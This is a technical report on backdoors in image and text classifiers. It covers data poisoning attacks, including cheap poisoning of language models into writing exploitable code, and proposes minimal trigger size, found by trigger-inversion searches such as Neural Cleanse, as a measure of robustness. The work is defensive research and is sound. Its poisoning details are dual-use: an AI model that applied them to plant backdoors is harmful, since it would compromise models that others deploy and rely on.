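# Minimal trigger size as a measure of backdoor robustness in image and text classifiers

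## Backdoors, triggers and how attacks are scored

A classifier is a computer model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. For example, it might sort photographs of road signs by type, or film reviews into positive and negative. A backdoor is a flaw that makes a classifier give one particular wrong answer whenever an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, while it still classifies ordinary inputs correctly. One measure of a classifier's resistance to backdoors is minimal trigger size, the size of the smallest trigger that works on most inputs. The larger that trigger has to be, the more robust the classifier is.

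Classifiers learn from a training set of inputs with correct labels. An attacker who can tamper with the training set can plant a backdoor by adding the trigger to some of the examples and giving them a false label. This is called poisoning. A model trained on the poisoned set learns to associate the trigger with the false label, along with learning its proper task.

### A traffic sign and a film review

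In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues poisoned a network that sorts 32-by-32-pixel images of German traffic signs into 43 classes. They chose one class at random as the target, stamped a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the bottom right corner of some training images, and relabelled those images as the target class. Across their experiments, they poisoned between 10% and 20% of the training data. The trained network put 97.40% of test images bearing the square into the target class. It classified 96.51% of images without the square correctly, against 96.83% for a network of the same design trained on clean data, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown little sign of the attack.

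In text, the trigger can be a single word. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, used meaningless rare strings such as "cf". Their sentiment classifier gave a sentence calling a film lifeless a 0.10% chance of being positive; with "cf" inserted before "lifeless", the chance rose to 100%. The word has to be rare because a common word would set off the backdoor by accident and expose it, and later training on clean text would tend to overwrite the association. Overwriting was a risk here because Kurita and colleagues poisoned a general-purpose language model, of the kind people download and train further on their own data, rather than the victim's own training set. The backdoor survived the further training.

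Other text triggers are longer or less visible. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019) inserted an innocuous sentence about having watched a film last weekend. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) also covers attacks whose trigger is an unusual grammatical structure, which the attacker creates by rephrasing the sentence without adding a fixed word.

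### Where the attack comes from, and what it costs now

The poisoning attack on neural networks dates from 2017, when *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg) considered a user who pays someone else to train a network, or downloads one, and accepts it if it scores well on test data the trainer has never seen. A poisoned network passes that check. In the paper's best-known experiment, the trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on a US stop sign. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an unpoisoned network. On handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the corner was enough to trigger the attack.

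BadNets is an outdated attack, but it is still a standard test for defences. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that BadNets was one of the two attacks researchers most often test against.

Poisoning a model has since become easier. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor every size, although 100 were not. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The backdoor simply made the models produce gibberish. In a subtler attack, described in Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear used ten poisoned examples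 to make a freely downloadable model write exploitable code, for under $100 and in about an hour. Both are demonstrations by researchers, so they are good evidence that the attack takes little money or data, but little evidence of how often anyone carries it out. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on the subject, treats the threat as real for both government and commercial systems and names data poisoning as the most common way of inserting a backdoor in the research literature. An attacker with access to the model itself can also alter its weights directly or hide the backdoor in its architecture.

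### Injected and natural, universal and label-specific

The backdoors described so far were all injected, meaning that somebody planted them. A natural backdoor is a trigger that works on a normally trained model, without anyone having planted it. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an ordinary sentiment classifier, downloaded from the internet, in which the word "tomatoes" flips the predicted sentiment of 90% of test reviews. An attacker can exploit either kind of backdoor, but a defender who only wants to know whether the supplier was honest has to tell them apart, because a working trigger does not by itself prove that anyone tampered with the model.

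Triggers also differ in which inputs they affect. The white square in Wang and colleagues' experiment is universal, meaning it makes the model classify images of every class as the target class. The yellow square in BadNets is label-specific, because it is meant to make the model misclassify only stop signs, as speed-limit signs.

A trigger is a fixed change that works across many inputs. It may be visible, as long as a person would still recognise the sign or understand the review. It differs from an adversarial example, which is a change computed to make a model misread one particular input and which generally has no effect when copied onto another image.

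### Two scores for an attack

An attacker wants the backdoor to work and wants nobody to notice it, so researchers report two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs, without the trigger, that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of trigger-carrying inputs that the model assigns to the target class. If $f$ is the classifier, $T(x)$ is the input $x$ with the trigger applied, $y_t$ is the target class and $X$ is the set of test inputs, then

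$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ in } X \text{ with } f(T(x)) = y_t}{\text{number of } x \text{ in } X}.$$

By the rule of thumb in *BFClass* (2021), successful attacks on text typically exceed 90%.

The choice of $X$ can make the success rate misleadingly high or low, and it sometimes gets too little care. If $X$ includes inputs that already belong to the target class, a trigger with no effect would score about 50% in a two-class problem with equal classes. Kurita and colleagues avoid this by counting only inputs from outside the target class, and they call the result the label flip rate. The success rate can also be too low if the trigger is label-specific. For example, a trigger that turns every stop sign into a speed limit and affects nothing else has a success rate of 100% on stop signs, but would score only about 2% in a test over all 43 classes of traffic sign.

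Even on the right inputs, an attack's success rate should be compared with an unpoisoned model's rate rather than with zero, because unpoisoned models also make mistakes. In Kurita and colleagues' experiments, the unpoisoned sentiment classifier labelled 4.2% of negative reviews containing the trigger words as positive. The poisoned versions mostly reached 100%, with clean accuracy within a point or two of the unpoisoned model's 92.9%. One plain poisoning attack, prepared on a different set of reviews from the victim's, reached only 14.5%, and clean accuracy fell to 83.1%. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) computes both scores for the backdoored model and for a clean counterpart on the same triggered samples.

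### One known trigger

Researchers also use the attack success rate to judge defences. They plant a backdoor, apply the defence, and measure how far the rate falls. Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of defence papers at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences report this rate, well above the shares that report clean accuracy.

The test uses one trigger, which the researchers planted themselves, so a low score afterwards shows only that this trigger no longer works. There is good evidence that other patterns also matter.

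Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, attacked poisoned image classifiers without knowing the planted trigger. They first put a noise-removing network in front of the classifier and averaged its answers over many noisy copies of each image. This makes the changes that alter the classifier's answer easier for a person to interpret. When they computed large changes of this kind for a handful of images, conspicuous patches of colour appeared. A person picked out a patch, cropped it or copied its colour into a square of 30 by 30 pixels, and pasted the square onto other images. In a five-class model, the best of these substitutes had a success rate of 89.20%, compared with 72.60% for the planted trigger, which was the same size but looked quite different. The same thing happened in all six of the main models they attacked,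 which covered three poisoning methods.

Sun and colleagues found no comparable patches in clean classifiers, but their search relied on a person to spot suspicious colours, so it is weak evidence that none exist. The "tomatoes" example suggests that clean text classifiers, at least, do have comparable triggers.

A substitute trigger can also be much smaller than the original. In one face-recognition model, the planted trigger was a square covering 7% of the image. Wang and colleagues used a computer search to find a pattern less than a tenth of that size, in a different part of the image, that activated the same backdoor with a success rate above 97.5%.

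These experiments used undefended models. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) reports that the backdoor often persists in defended models after the attack success rate has dropped, and that a modified trigger reactivates it more easily when more of it remains.

Suppose, then, that two defences each cut the success rate of the white square to 2%. After the first, a square of 3 by 3 pixels in another corner still works on nearly every image. After the second, nothing smaller than 10 by 10 works anywhere. Attack success rate gives the two defences the same mark. To tell them apart one has to turn the measurement round: fix the success rate, at 99% for instance, and ask how small a trigger can be and still reach it. The answer is the minimal trigger size, and it depends on the model without depending on which trigger an attacker happened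 to choose. (Measured from one named class to another, it is the class distance.)

### Two meanings of "backdoor robustness"

In this report, "robustness" means the model's resistance to triggers, which helps the defender. Some papers instead apply the word to the backdoor, whose robustness helps the attacker.

A backdoor is robust in the attacker's sense if it still works when the trigger is distorted. Gu and colleagues photographed a stop sign with a Post-it note stuck to it, and their network classified the photograph as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence, even though the original trigger was a digital square. In language models, partial or approximate versions of a planted trigger can also activate the backdoor, as Microsoft's security team found, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). However, Souly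 and colleagues found that similar-looking but distinct triggers mostly failed to activate their backdoors. Some authors also call a backdoor robust if it survives changes to the model. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, for example, assesses robustness by pruning the network and by training it further.

If half of a planted square is enough to set off the backdoor, the minimal trigger size is at most half the square, even though the attacker planted the whole square. A backdoor that still works when part of its trigger is missing therefore makes the model less robust in the defender's sense.

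### Measuring the size of a change

Finding the smallest trigger requires a measure of size. For images, this is usually one of four norms, each of which turns a list of changes to pixel values into a single number.

A grey image might have four pixels with brightness values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Change A brightens the second pixel by 0.3, darkens the third by 0.4 and leaves the others unchanged. Change B shifts every pixel by 0.2, darkening the third and brightening the rest.

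| Norm | What it measures | Change A: (0, 0.3, −0.4, 0) | Change B: (0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of entries changed | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squares | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 | √(4 × 0.04) = 0.4 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Change A is smaller under L0 and L1, but change B is smaller under L2 and L-infinity. A sticker resembles A because it alters a few pixels a great deal, while a faint tint over the whole picture resembles B. The choice of norm can therefore affect which of two triggers counts as smaller, and so possibly which of two models counts as more robust.

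Sun and colleagues define the size of a trigger on a given image $x$ as the norm of the difference between the image with the trigger and the image without it, $\lVert T(x) - x \rVert_p$, where $p$ is the order of the norm. For a patch, this size depends on the background. The white 4 by 4 square covers 16 pixels, each with three colour values, so on a black background it changes 48 values by 1 each and its L1 norm is 48. On a mid-grey background it changes each value by only 0.5, so the norm is 24, and on a white background the norm is zero. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how much of the image the patch replaces, which for this square is 16 pixels on any background.

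## The smallest trigger as a distance between classes

A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each class. To make a stop sign pass for a speed-limit sign, an attacker has to move the picture from one region to the other, which normally takes a large change. In a backdoored classifier, as Wang and colleagues explain it, an image with the trigger lands in the target region whatever else it shows, so the change needed is never larger than the trigger.

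They state this as two observations. Let $\delta_{i\to t}$ be the smallest change that sends all inputs of class $i$ to the target class $t$, and let $|T_t|$ be the size of a trigger $T_t$ that does so. Then

$$\delta_{i\to t} \le |T_t|.$$

This is true almost by definition, because the trigger is itself one of the changes that do the job. The second observation concerns universal triggers. If $\delta_{\forall\to t}$ is the smallest change that sends inputs of every class to $t$, a model with a backdoor into class $t$ should satisfy

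$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \le |T_t| \ll \min_{i\neq t}\,\delta_{\forall\to i},$$

where $\ll$ means "is much smaller than". The left half again follows from the definition. The right half is a prediction, and it rests on two assumptions: that the attacker keeps the trigger small to avoid notice, and that the classes nobody tampered with are hard to reach.

The second assumption can fail even in a clean model. Tao, Liu and colleagues, in *Model Orthogonalization* (2022), examined a normally trained classifier of everyday photographs, each 224 by 224 pixels. They found a pattern equivalent to about 14 by 14 pixels that made the classifier label over 90% of turtles as birds. The pattern they found for making it label dogs as cats was about 70% larger, although dogs and cats look much more alike to a person than turtles and birds do.

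### The definition and its direction

Tao and colleagues define class distance formally as

$$\lVert a \to b \rVert = \min_{T}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert T(x) - x \rVert\,\big].$$

Here $a$ is the victim class, $b$ is the target class, and $x$ is a random input from class $a$. $T$ is a transformation, a rule for changing any input, such as pasting a square into the corner. A transformation is eligible only if it makes the model assign every input of class $a$ to class $b$. The norm $\lVert T(x) - x \rVert$ is the size of the change to one input, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over class $a$, estimated in practice from a sample of images. The minimum is the smallest average change among eligible transformations.

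An eligible transformation nearly always exists, since an attacker could paste a complete picture of a bird over every turtle. A trigger that large is hardly an attack, but its size is an upper bound on the distance.

The paper treats the norm as constant across images when the trigger is a fixed pattern. This holds for a pattern added to the image, but not for a patch that overwrites pixels, like the white square. The experiments therefore record the size of the mask, which is the same on every image. The mask is an array of values from 0 to 1 that set how much the trigger pattern replaces each pixel.

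The distance from $a$ to $b$ usually differs from the distance from $b$ to $a$. The first depends on how far the samples of $a$ lie from the boundary between the two regions, and the second on how far those of $b$ lie from it. If the samples of $a$ lie up to 10 units from the boundary and those of $b$ up to 3 units, moving all of $a$ across takes a shift of 10, while moving all of $b$ across takes a shift of 3.

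Tao and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of classes, in both directions, in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Over 100 repetitions with different images, the distance from car to ship averaged 85 and the distance from ship to car averaged 47, each with a standard deviation of about 4. The average distance from ship to the other nine classes was also shorter, at 50, than the average distance from those classes to ship, at 69.

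If a universal trigger must succeed on every input, it has to work on the hardest victim class, so its size is at least the largest distance from any victim class to the target class.

### Ten samples and a boundary

The definition requires $T$ to work on every input of the victim class. Researchers rarely require this when they measure trigger size, and a small example shows how much the choice matters.

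Suppose that class $a$ has ten samples, lying 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units from a straight boundary, with class $b$ on the other side. Count a sample as having crossed once it reaches the boundary. The smallest adversarial change to any one sample is 1, because the nearest sample needs to move only that far. A trigger has to apply the same shift to all ten:

| Share of samples that must cross | Smallest common shift |
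|---|---|
| 10% | 1 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 100% | 10 |

All four rows describe the same model. A class distance is therefore meaningless without its success threshold, and it is better to write the threshold into the definition. With $\tau$ for the required attack success rate on class $a$,

$$d_\tau(a\to b) = \min\{\,\text{size of } T \;:\; \text{ASR of } T \text{ from } a \text{ to } b \ge \tau\,\}.$$

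Raising $\tau$ can only raise the distance or leave it unchanged, since fewer triggers qualify.

Stopping short of 100% keeps a single unusual sample from determining the distance. If the farthest sample lay 40 units from the boundary instead of 10, perhaps because it was an odd photograph or had the wrong label, the distance at 100% would rise from 10 to 40, while the distance at 90% would still be 9.

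Wang and colleagues required more than 99% of images to change class. They report that their detection results were not sensitive to this threshold, but detection compares the classes of one model at a single threshold, so the trigger sizes may still depend on it. Tao and colleagues required 90 out of 100 images to change class, so their measurements are for an easier task than the one they define.

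Strictly, even the first observation needs a threshold. The white square in the traffic-sign network had a success rate of 97.40%, so its size is an upper bound on the minimal trigger size at a 97% threshold but not at 99%. The overall success rate also doesn't show whether a universal trigger works on every class. With 43 classes of equal size, a trigger could fail on every image of four victim classes and still pass a 90% threshold.

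The number of images also affects the measured distance, though less. When Tao and colleagues doubled the sample from 100 to 200 images, the average class distance in their CIFAR-10 network rose from 57.48 to 61.31.

### Adversarial examples and universal perturbations

Class distance resembles two older measures. The first is the margin, the distance from a single input to the nearest boundary, which is also the size of the smallest adversarial change to that input. In the example, the ten margins range from 1 to 10 and average 5.5.

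The formula for class distance would give this same average if $T$ could change each input differently. Class distance differs from the average margin because Tao and colleagues consider only static triggers, which apply one fixed pattern to every image.

The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose a second model's ten samples all lie 4 units from the boundary. An attacker who can change each sample separately by up to 3 units fools the first model on three samples and the second on none, so the second has better adversarial robustness. But a single shift of 4 units moves all ten of the second model's samples across the boundary, while the first model needs a shift of 9 or 10.

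The size of the smallest trigger depends on the direction in which each sample must move to cross the boundary, as well as on the distance. Suppose that ten samples each lie 1 unit from a boundary. If the shortest way across points in the same direction for all of them, one shift of length 1 is enough. If the ten directions are all at right angles to one another, a common shift has to move 1 unit along each, so its L2 length is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, even though every margin is still 1.

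Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, proved a general result of this kind. If boundaries are flat near each image, every image lies 1 unit from its boundary, and the shortest ways across lie almost entirely within $m$ dimensions, then some shift with a length of order $\sqrt{m}$, either added or subtracted, changes the label of most images. In real networks $m$ is too large for this to explain how small the successful shifts are. The paper's fuller explanation is that boundaries bend towards the images along certain directions, which many images share. In a small CIFAR-10 network, random shifts along these directions changed the labels of nearly 85% of unseen images, at a fifth of the length that ordinary random noise would need.

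Such a shift is called a universal adversarial perturbation, and it is the second of the older measures. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) defined it as a fixed pattern $v$ whose norm is at most $\xi$ and which, when added to natural images, changes the label of at least a share $1-\delta$ of them. Here $\delta$ is a tolerated failure rate, unlike the $\delta$ in Wang and colleagues' observations. They found patterns that changed no pixel value by more than 10, on a scale of about 250, and fooled six well-known networks on 77.8% to 93.7% of new images.

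A universal perturbation is similar to a trigger because one pattern works on many images, but it counts as successful if it causes any wrong label, while a trigger has to produce a particular one. The usual limit on how much any one pixel can change also favours a faint pattern across the whole image, whereas a patch can change a few pixels by any amount. Researchers normally fix the size of the perturbation and report how often it works. To measure minimal trigger size, they would instead fix the success rate and find the smallest trigger that reaches it.

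Experiments confirm that one measure can change without the other. Tao and colleagues hardened a CIFAR-10 network with their own method, a form of extra training meant to make the smallest working triggers larger. The average class distance doubled from 53.49 to 109.70, while robustness to per-image attacks did not change. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because ordinary networks have very little robustness to per-image attacks to begin with.

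A clearer case is a network for reading house numbers that had already been through adversarial training (training on images altered to fool it). After a backdoor-erasing method was applied, its accuracy under per-image attack fell from 51.2% to 31.1%, yet its average class distance rose from 90.10 to 102.76. Training against universal perturbations raised the average class distance from 53.49 to 96.00 in one CIFAR-10 network but lowered it from 60.67 to 57.56 in another.

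The measures are still related. Adversarial training of the first CIFAR-10 design raised the average class distance to 209.59, about four times that of the normally trained version, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.52% to 74.87%. A defender can expect adversarial training to give some protection against triggers, but has to measure the class distance to know how much.

### The attacker's trigger and the smallest one

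Papers on backdoors often report the trigger size the attacker chose rather than a minimum. In a separate paper on trigger design, Abad and colleagues list the sizes used in published patch attacks, which range from a single pixel to 25% of the image.

They also trained thousands of poisoned models to see how the choice affects the attack. In one setting, with 1% of the training images poisoned, widening a black square from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised the attack success rate from 40% to more than 90%. An attacker can use this result to choose a trigger large enough for the network to learn from the poisoned data, but a defender can't use it to determine how small a trigger the finished network will respond to.

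Wang and colleagues compared the two sizes directly. They searched six poisoned models for the smallest working trigger and set its mask size beside that of the planted one:

| Poisoned model | Planted trigger (pixels) | Smallest trigger found |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.00 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.71 |
| Faces from YouTube | 25 | 22.79 |
| Faces of public figures | 576 | 171.11 |
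| Faces, square trigger | 3,481 | 311.24 |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574.24 |

The sizes found are not whole numbers because a mask can replace a pixel partially.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the gaps. A network may not learn the exact shape and colour of the planted trigger, so a slightly different pattern can work better. The search also penalises size, which removes pixels the backdoor does not need. The gaps are widest in the last two models, whose attackers designed the trigger to excite particular units inside the network. Wang and colleagues argue that this also affects other units, so a wider range of patterns sets off the backdoor.

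The size of the planted trigger still matters. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square in the traffic-sign network from 4 by 4 to 16 by 16 pixels, the smallest trigger they could find grew too.

### Why a search gives only an upper bound

Any trigger found by an attacker or a computer search gives only an upper bound on the minimal trigger size. For example, if a 25-pixel patch reaches the required success rate, the minimum is at most 25 pixels and could be smaller. Finding a tiny trigger therefore proves that a model is vulnerable, but the model may still be vulnerable if a search finds none.

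Tao and colleagues ran their search three times for each pair of classes, from different random starting points, and kept the smallest result. Each run gives an upper bound on the minimal trigger size, so the smallest result is the closest to the true value.

Even the upper bound is valid only if the success rate holds on new images. A search may find a pattern that works on the images it was given but on few others. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a universal perturbation for one network from 10,000 images, and it fooled the network on 80.8% of those images and 78.9% of new ones. When they used only 500 images, the rate on new ones was just over 30%.

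The result also depends on which triggers the search can consider. For one normally trained CIFAR-10 network, Tao and colleagues measured an average class distance of 60.67 with Wang and colleagues' search and 166.12 with another search, ABS. Wang and colleagues' search can blend the trigger with the original pixel, whereas ABS must either replace a pixel completely or leave it unchanged. Blending includes complete replacement as a special case, so allowing it can only lower the true minimum. Both searches gave the same ranking of the original network and three treated versions of it, but hardening doubled the average class distance, to 121.64, with Wang and colleagues' search and nearly tripled it, to 490.25, with ABS.

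Numbers from different papers are even harder to compare. Tao and colleagues report an average class distance of 195.90 for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. *DECK* (2022), which studies triggers that change the whole image, reports 32.98 for what appears to be the same network, with identical accuracy and robustness. Both papers use a threshold of 90% and keep the smallest of three runs, but they generate their triggers differently.

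The measured distance between classes may increase after hardening because small triggers no longer work, or because the search has become worse at finding those that still do. If several different searches also fail to find small triggers, the second explanation is less likely, but only a provable lower bound on the distance can rule it out.

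## Finding the smallest patch in an image classifier

Testers usually look for small patches by trigger inversion, which means searching a trained model for a trigger without knowing what an attacker may have planted. Most versions build on Neural Cleanse, a search that Wang and colleagues introduced in the paper of the same name. A tester needs the model and some correctly labelled clean images, but no images containing the trigger. The search starts with a random patch and repeatedly adjusts it to fool the model more often while covering less of the image. Since any class could be the attacker's target, the tester runs a separate search for each one.

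### A patch that can change gradually

A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern $\Delta$ holds a colour for every pixel of the image, and the mask $m$ holds a number from 0 to 1 for every pixel. Together they turn a clean image $x$ into

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta,$$

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.2 in the image and 1 in the pattern. A mask value of 0 leaves it at 0.2, a value of 1 changes it to 1, and a value of 0.25 gives 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.4.

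A real sticker corresponds to a mask made up entirely of zeros and ones. There are more than 10³⁴ ways to choose 16 pixels from a 32-by-32 image, so trying such masks one by one is infeasible. Allowing values between 0 and 1 makes it possible to use gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change in each number would affect the result, then adjusts all the numbers slightly to improve it. This wouldn't work if each mask value had to be either 0 or 1, because the values couldn't change by tiny amounts.

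The search measures the size of a trigger by the L1 norm of its mask, which is the sum of the mask values. For a mask of zeros and ones, this is the number of pixels replaced. The L0 norm would count pixels directly, but gradient descent can't minimize it because it stays the same when a mask value falls from 1 to 0.4. The same change lowers the L1 norm by 0.6. The drawback of the L1 norm is that ten pixels blended at a tenth of full strength count the same as one pixel replaced completely.

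### The objective and the search

Wang and colleagues look for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

over the clean images. Here $f(x')$ stands for the probabilities that the model gives to the classes, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the target class $y_t$. The loss is about 0.01 if the model gives the target class a probability of 99%, and 4.6 if it gives it 1%. The second term penalises size, and the number $\lambda$ sets how heavily.

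Suppose the search chooses between patch A, with a mask size of 20 and an average loss of 0.02, and patch B, with a mask size of 12 and an average loss of 0.10. If $\lambda$ is 0.001, A scores 0.040 and B scores 0.112, so the search picks A. If $\lambda$ is 0.05, A scores 1.02 and B scores 0.70, so it picks B. But if B works on only 97% of the images and the required rate is 99%, B doesn't qualify, and $\lambda$ was too high.

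Nobody knows the right $\lambda$ in advance, so Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search to keep the success rate above 99%. In effect, $\lambda$ can rise while the success rate is above that threshold and has to fall when the rate drops below it.

The version of the search that Tao and colleagues use for hardening returns the smallest successful patch found during the run, which is not always the last patch. After every step, the program checks whether the patch reaches the required success rate with a smaller mask than any earlier successful patch. If so, it saves the patch and adds a little random noise to the mask and pattern before continuing, which helps the search get out of dead ends.

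### Why the recovered patch is smaller than the planted one

In Wang and colleagues' six poisoned models, the patches found by the search were between 9% and 92% of the size of the planted ones. The size penalty partly explains why they were smaller. It adds $\lambda$ to the loss for every unit of mask, so the search keeps a pixel only if removing it would raise the classification loss by more than it would lower the penalty.

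The recovered patches also show that the models had not learned the planted triggers exactly. In the four models poisoned with a plain white square, the recovered patch was in the same place as the original, but some pixels were missing, and in colour images many of the remaining pixels were not white. In the other two models, the recovered patch was in a different part of the image.

To check whether these patches still used the planted backdoor, Wang and colleagues measured the internal units most involved in it. In the traffic-sign model, the average activation of those units was 43 on clean images, 270 with the recovered patch and 304 with the planted one. In the face model with the 3,481-pixel square, the figures were 2.1, 8.1 and 17.1. The recovered patch in the face model activated the units less than half as strongly as the planted one, but still changed the model's answer almost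 every time.

One run of the search returns only one patch, even if the model has several backdoors. When Wang and colleagues planted nine white-square triggers in different positions, all with the same target class, a single run found one of them. The measurement is still correct if the search finds the smallest patch, but the result doesn't show whether it has.

### A recipe for measuring class distance

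To compare models, researchers have to run the search in the same way every time. Tao and colleagues measure the distance from class $a$ to class $b$ as follows:

1. Pick 100 random images of class $a$ that were not used for training.
2. Starting from a random mask and pattern, run the Neural Cleanse search for 1,000 epochs (passes through the images), looking for the smallest mask that sends at least 90 of the 100 images to class $b$.
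3. Run the search three times in all, with different random starting points, and keep the smallest mask.

Tao and colleagues' published code runs the search three times for each ordered pair of victim and target classes, using the random seeds 0, 1 and 2. It prints the results as a matrix, with a row for each victim class and a column for each target class. A model with ten classes has 90 ordered pairs and so requires 270 searches, while a model with 43 classes requires 5,418.

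When Tao and colleagues repeated the measurement with 100 different sets of images, the distance for the CIFAR-10 network averaged 57.48, with a standard deviation of 4.56, or about 8% of the average. For a network that classifies house numbers, the average was 69.25 and the standard deviation 5.42. A difference of three or four units between two models on a single class pair could therefore easily be due to the choice of images.

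ABS, the other search they tried, turns up the activation of individual units in the network to find those that push many images into the same class, then searches for a trigger that excites those units. Both searches ranked the four networks in the same order, but they gave different sizes for the improvements. One backdoor-erasing method increased class distances by an average of 4% when measured with Neural Cleanse and 43% when measured with ABS. The matching order is only modest support for trusting the ranking, since all four networks were versions of a single network, and the percentages differ too much between searches to be given much weight.

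Trigger sizes are also reported on different scales. Wang and colleagues use one mask value per pixel, so a fully replaced pixel adds 1 to the size. Some other measurements add up the red, green and blue values separately, so the same pixel adds 3. The turtle-to-bird pattern had a size of 615 on this second scale. Dividing by 3 gives an area equivalent to 205 fully replaced pixels, or about 14 by 14. If the mask is faint, the pattern can extend over much more of the image.

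### Local minima

The search gives consistent results across repeated measurements, but it could consistently miss the smallest patch. Gradient descent improves the starting patch through small changes, so it can stop at a local minimum, where no small change helps even though a quite different patch would be much smaller.

Tao, Shen and colleagues, in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), trace much of the problem to the multiplication of mask and pattern. In the formula for $x'$, the effect of a small change in a pixel's pattern colour is proportional to $m$, and the effect of a small change in its mask value is proportional to $\Delta - x$. If the mask value is close to 0, the search gets almost no information about which colour would work better. If the pattern colour is close to the original colour, it gets almost no information about whether a stronger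 mask would help. The search may therefore fail to change a pixel that needs both a new colour and a stronger mask.

They demonstrated the effect on a normally trained classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used 50 images of loggerhead turtles to search for a trigger that would make the classifier label turtles as kangaroos, then tested it on other turtle images. Neural Cleanse returned a trigger that changed about 27,000 of the image's 50,176 pixels and worked on 28% of the test images. Their own method's trigger changed only 822 pixels and worked on 70%. When they kept only the 822 strongest pixels of the Neural Cleanse trigger, its success rate fell to 22%.

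The results were similar for smaller images. To make a CIFAR-10 network mistake planes for dogs, Neural Cleanse changed 725 of 1,024 pixels and succeeded on 66% of test images, while the new method changed 39 pixels and succeeded on 83%. Most of the 725 pixels had mask values below 0.1, but at least some of these mattered, since the success rate dropped quickly once fewer than about 150 pixels were left.

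Neural Cleanse minimises the sum of the mask values, which can be small even when hundreds of faint pixels are changed, so counting pixels makes it look worse than its own measure would. For one house-number network, Tao, Shen and colleagues report an average trigger size of 55.11 with Neural Cleanse and 32.83 with their method, a much narrower gap. On ImageNet, both searches had to reach a 90% success rate on the 50 images they were given, but across eight class pairs the new method's triggers averaged 62% on other images and Neural Cleanse's averaged 42%. Strictly, then, none of these sizes is an upper bound on the minimal trigger size at a 90% threshold.

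### Counting pixels with a smooth curve

The new method has no mask. It changes each colour value directly, using the function $s(b) = \tfrac12(\tanh b + 1)$, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. For example, $s(-3)$ is 0.002, $s(0)$ is 0.5 and $s(3)$ is 0.998. Each colour value has two variables of its own, $b_p$ for brightening and $b_n$ for darkening, and the new value is

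$$x' = x + 255\,s(b_p) - 255\,s(b_n),$$

cut off at 0 and 255, the limits of the colour scale.

The size penalty sums similar curves over all pixels. For each pixel it takes the largest of the three brightening values (red, green and blue) and the largest of the three darkening values, with every $b$ divided by 10 to make the curve gentler. An unchanged pixel adds almost nothing, and a pixel pushed to the limit in one direction adds about 1. The total therefore approximates the L0 norm, the number of pixels changed, but is smooth enough for gradient descent. Because only the largest of the three colour values counts, changing a pixel's other two colours after the first adds little or nothing to the penalty.

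With two curves, "no change" is on a flat part of both. A single curve running from full darkening to full brightening would be simpler, but "no change" would lie in the middle, where the curve is steepest and a pixel is unlikely to settle.

The new method also finds smaller patches in poisoned models. In one model from TrojAI, the US research programme on backdoors, Neural Cleanse recovered a planted polygon as a patch of 381 pixels, while the new method recovered it as a patch of 86. In another model, the figures were 616 and 351. Judged by the Neural Cleanse figures alone, both models would have seemed harder to attack than they were.

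Tao, Shen and colleagues also adapted a well-known method for making adversarial examples. The method deletes the least important pixels after each round and can't restore them later. On the turtles and kangaroos, it ran for 18 hours and produced a trigger of about 2,000 pixels that didn't work on any of the new images.

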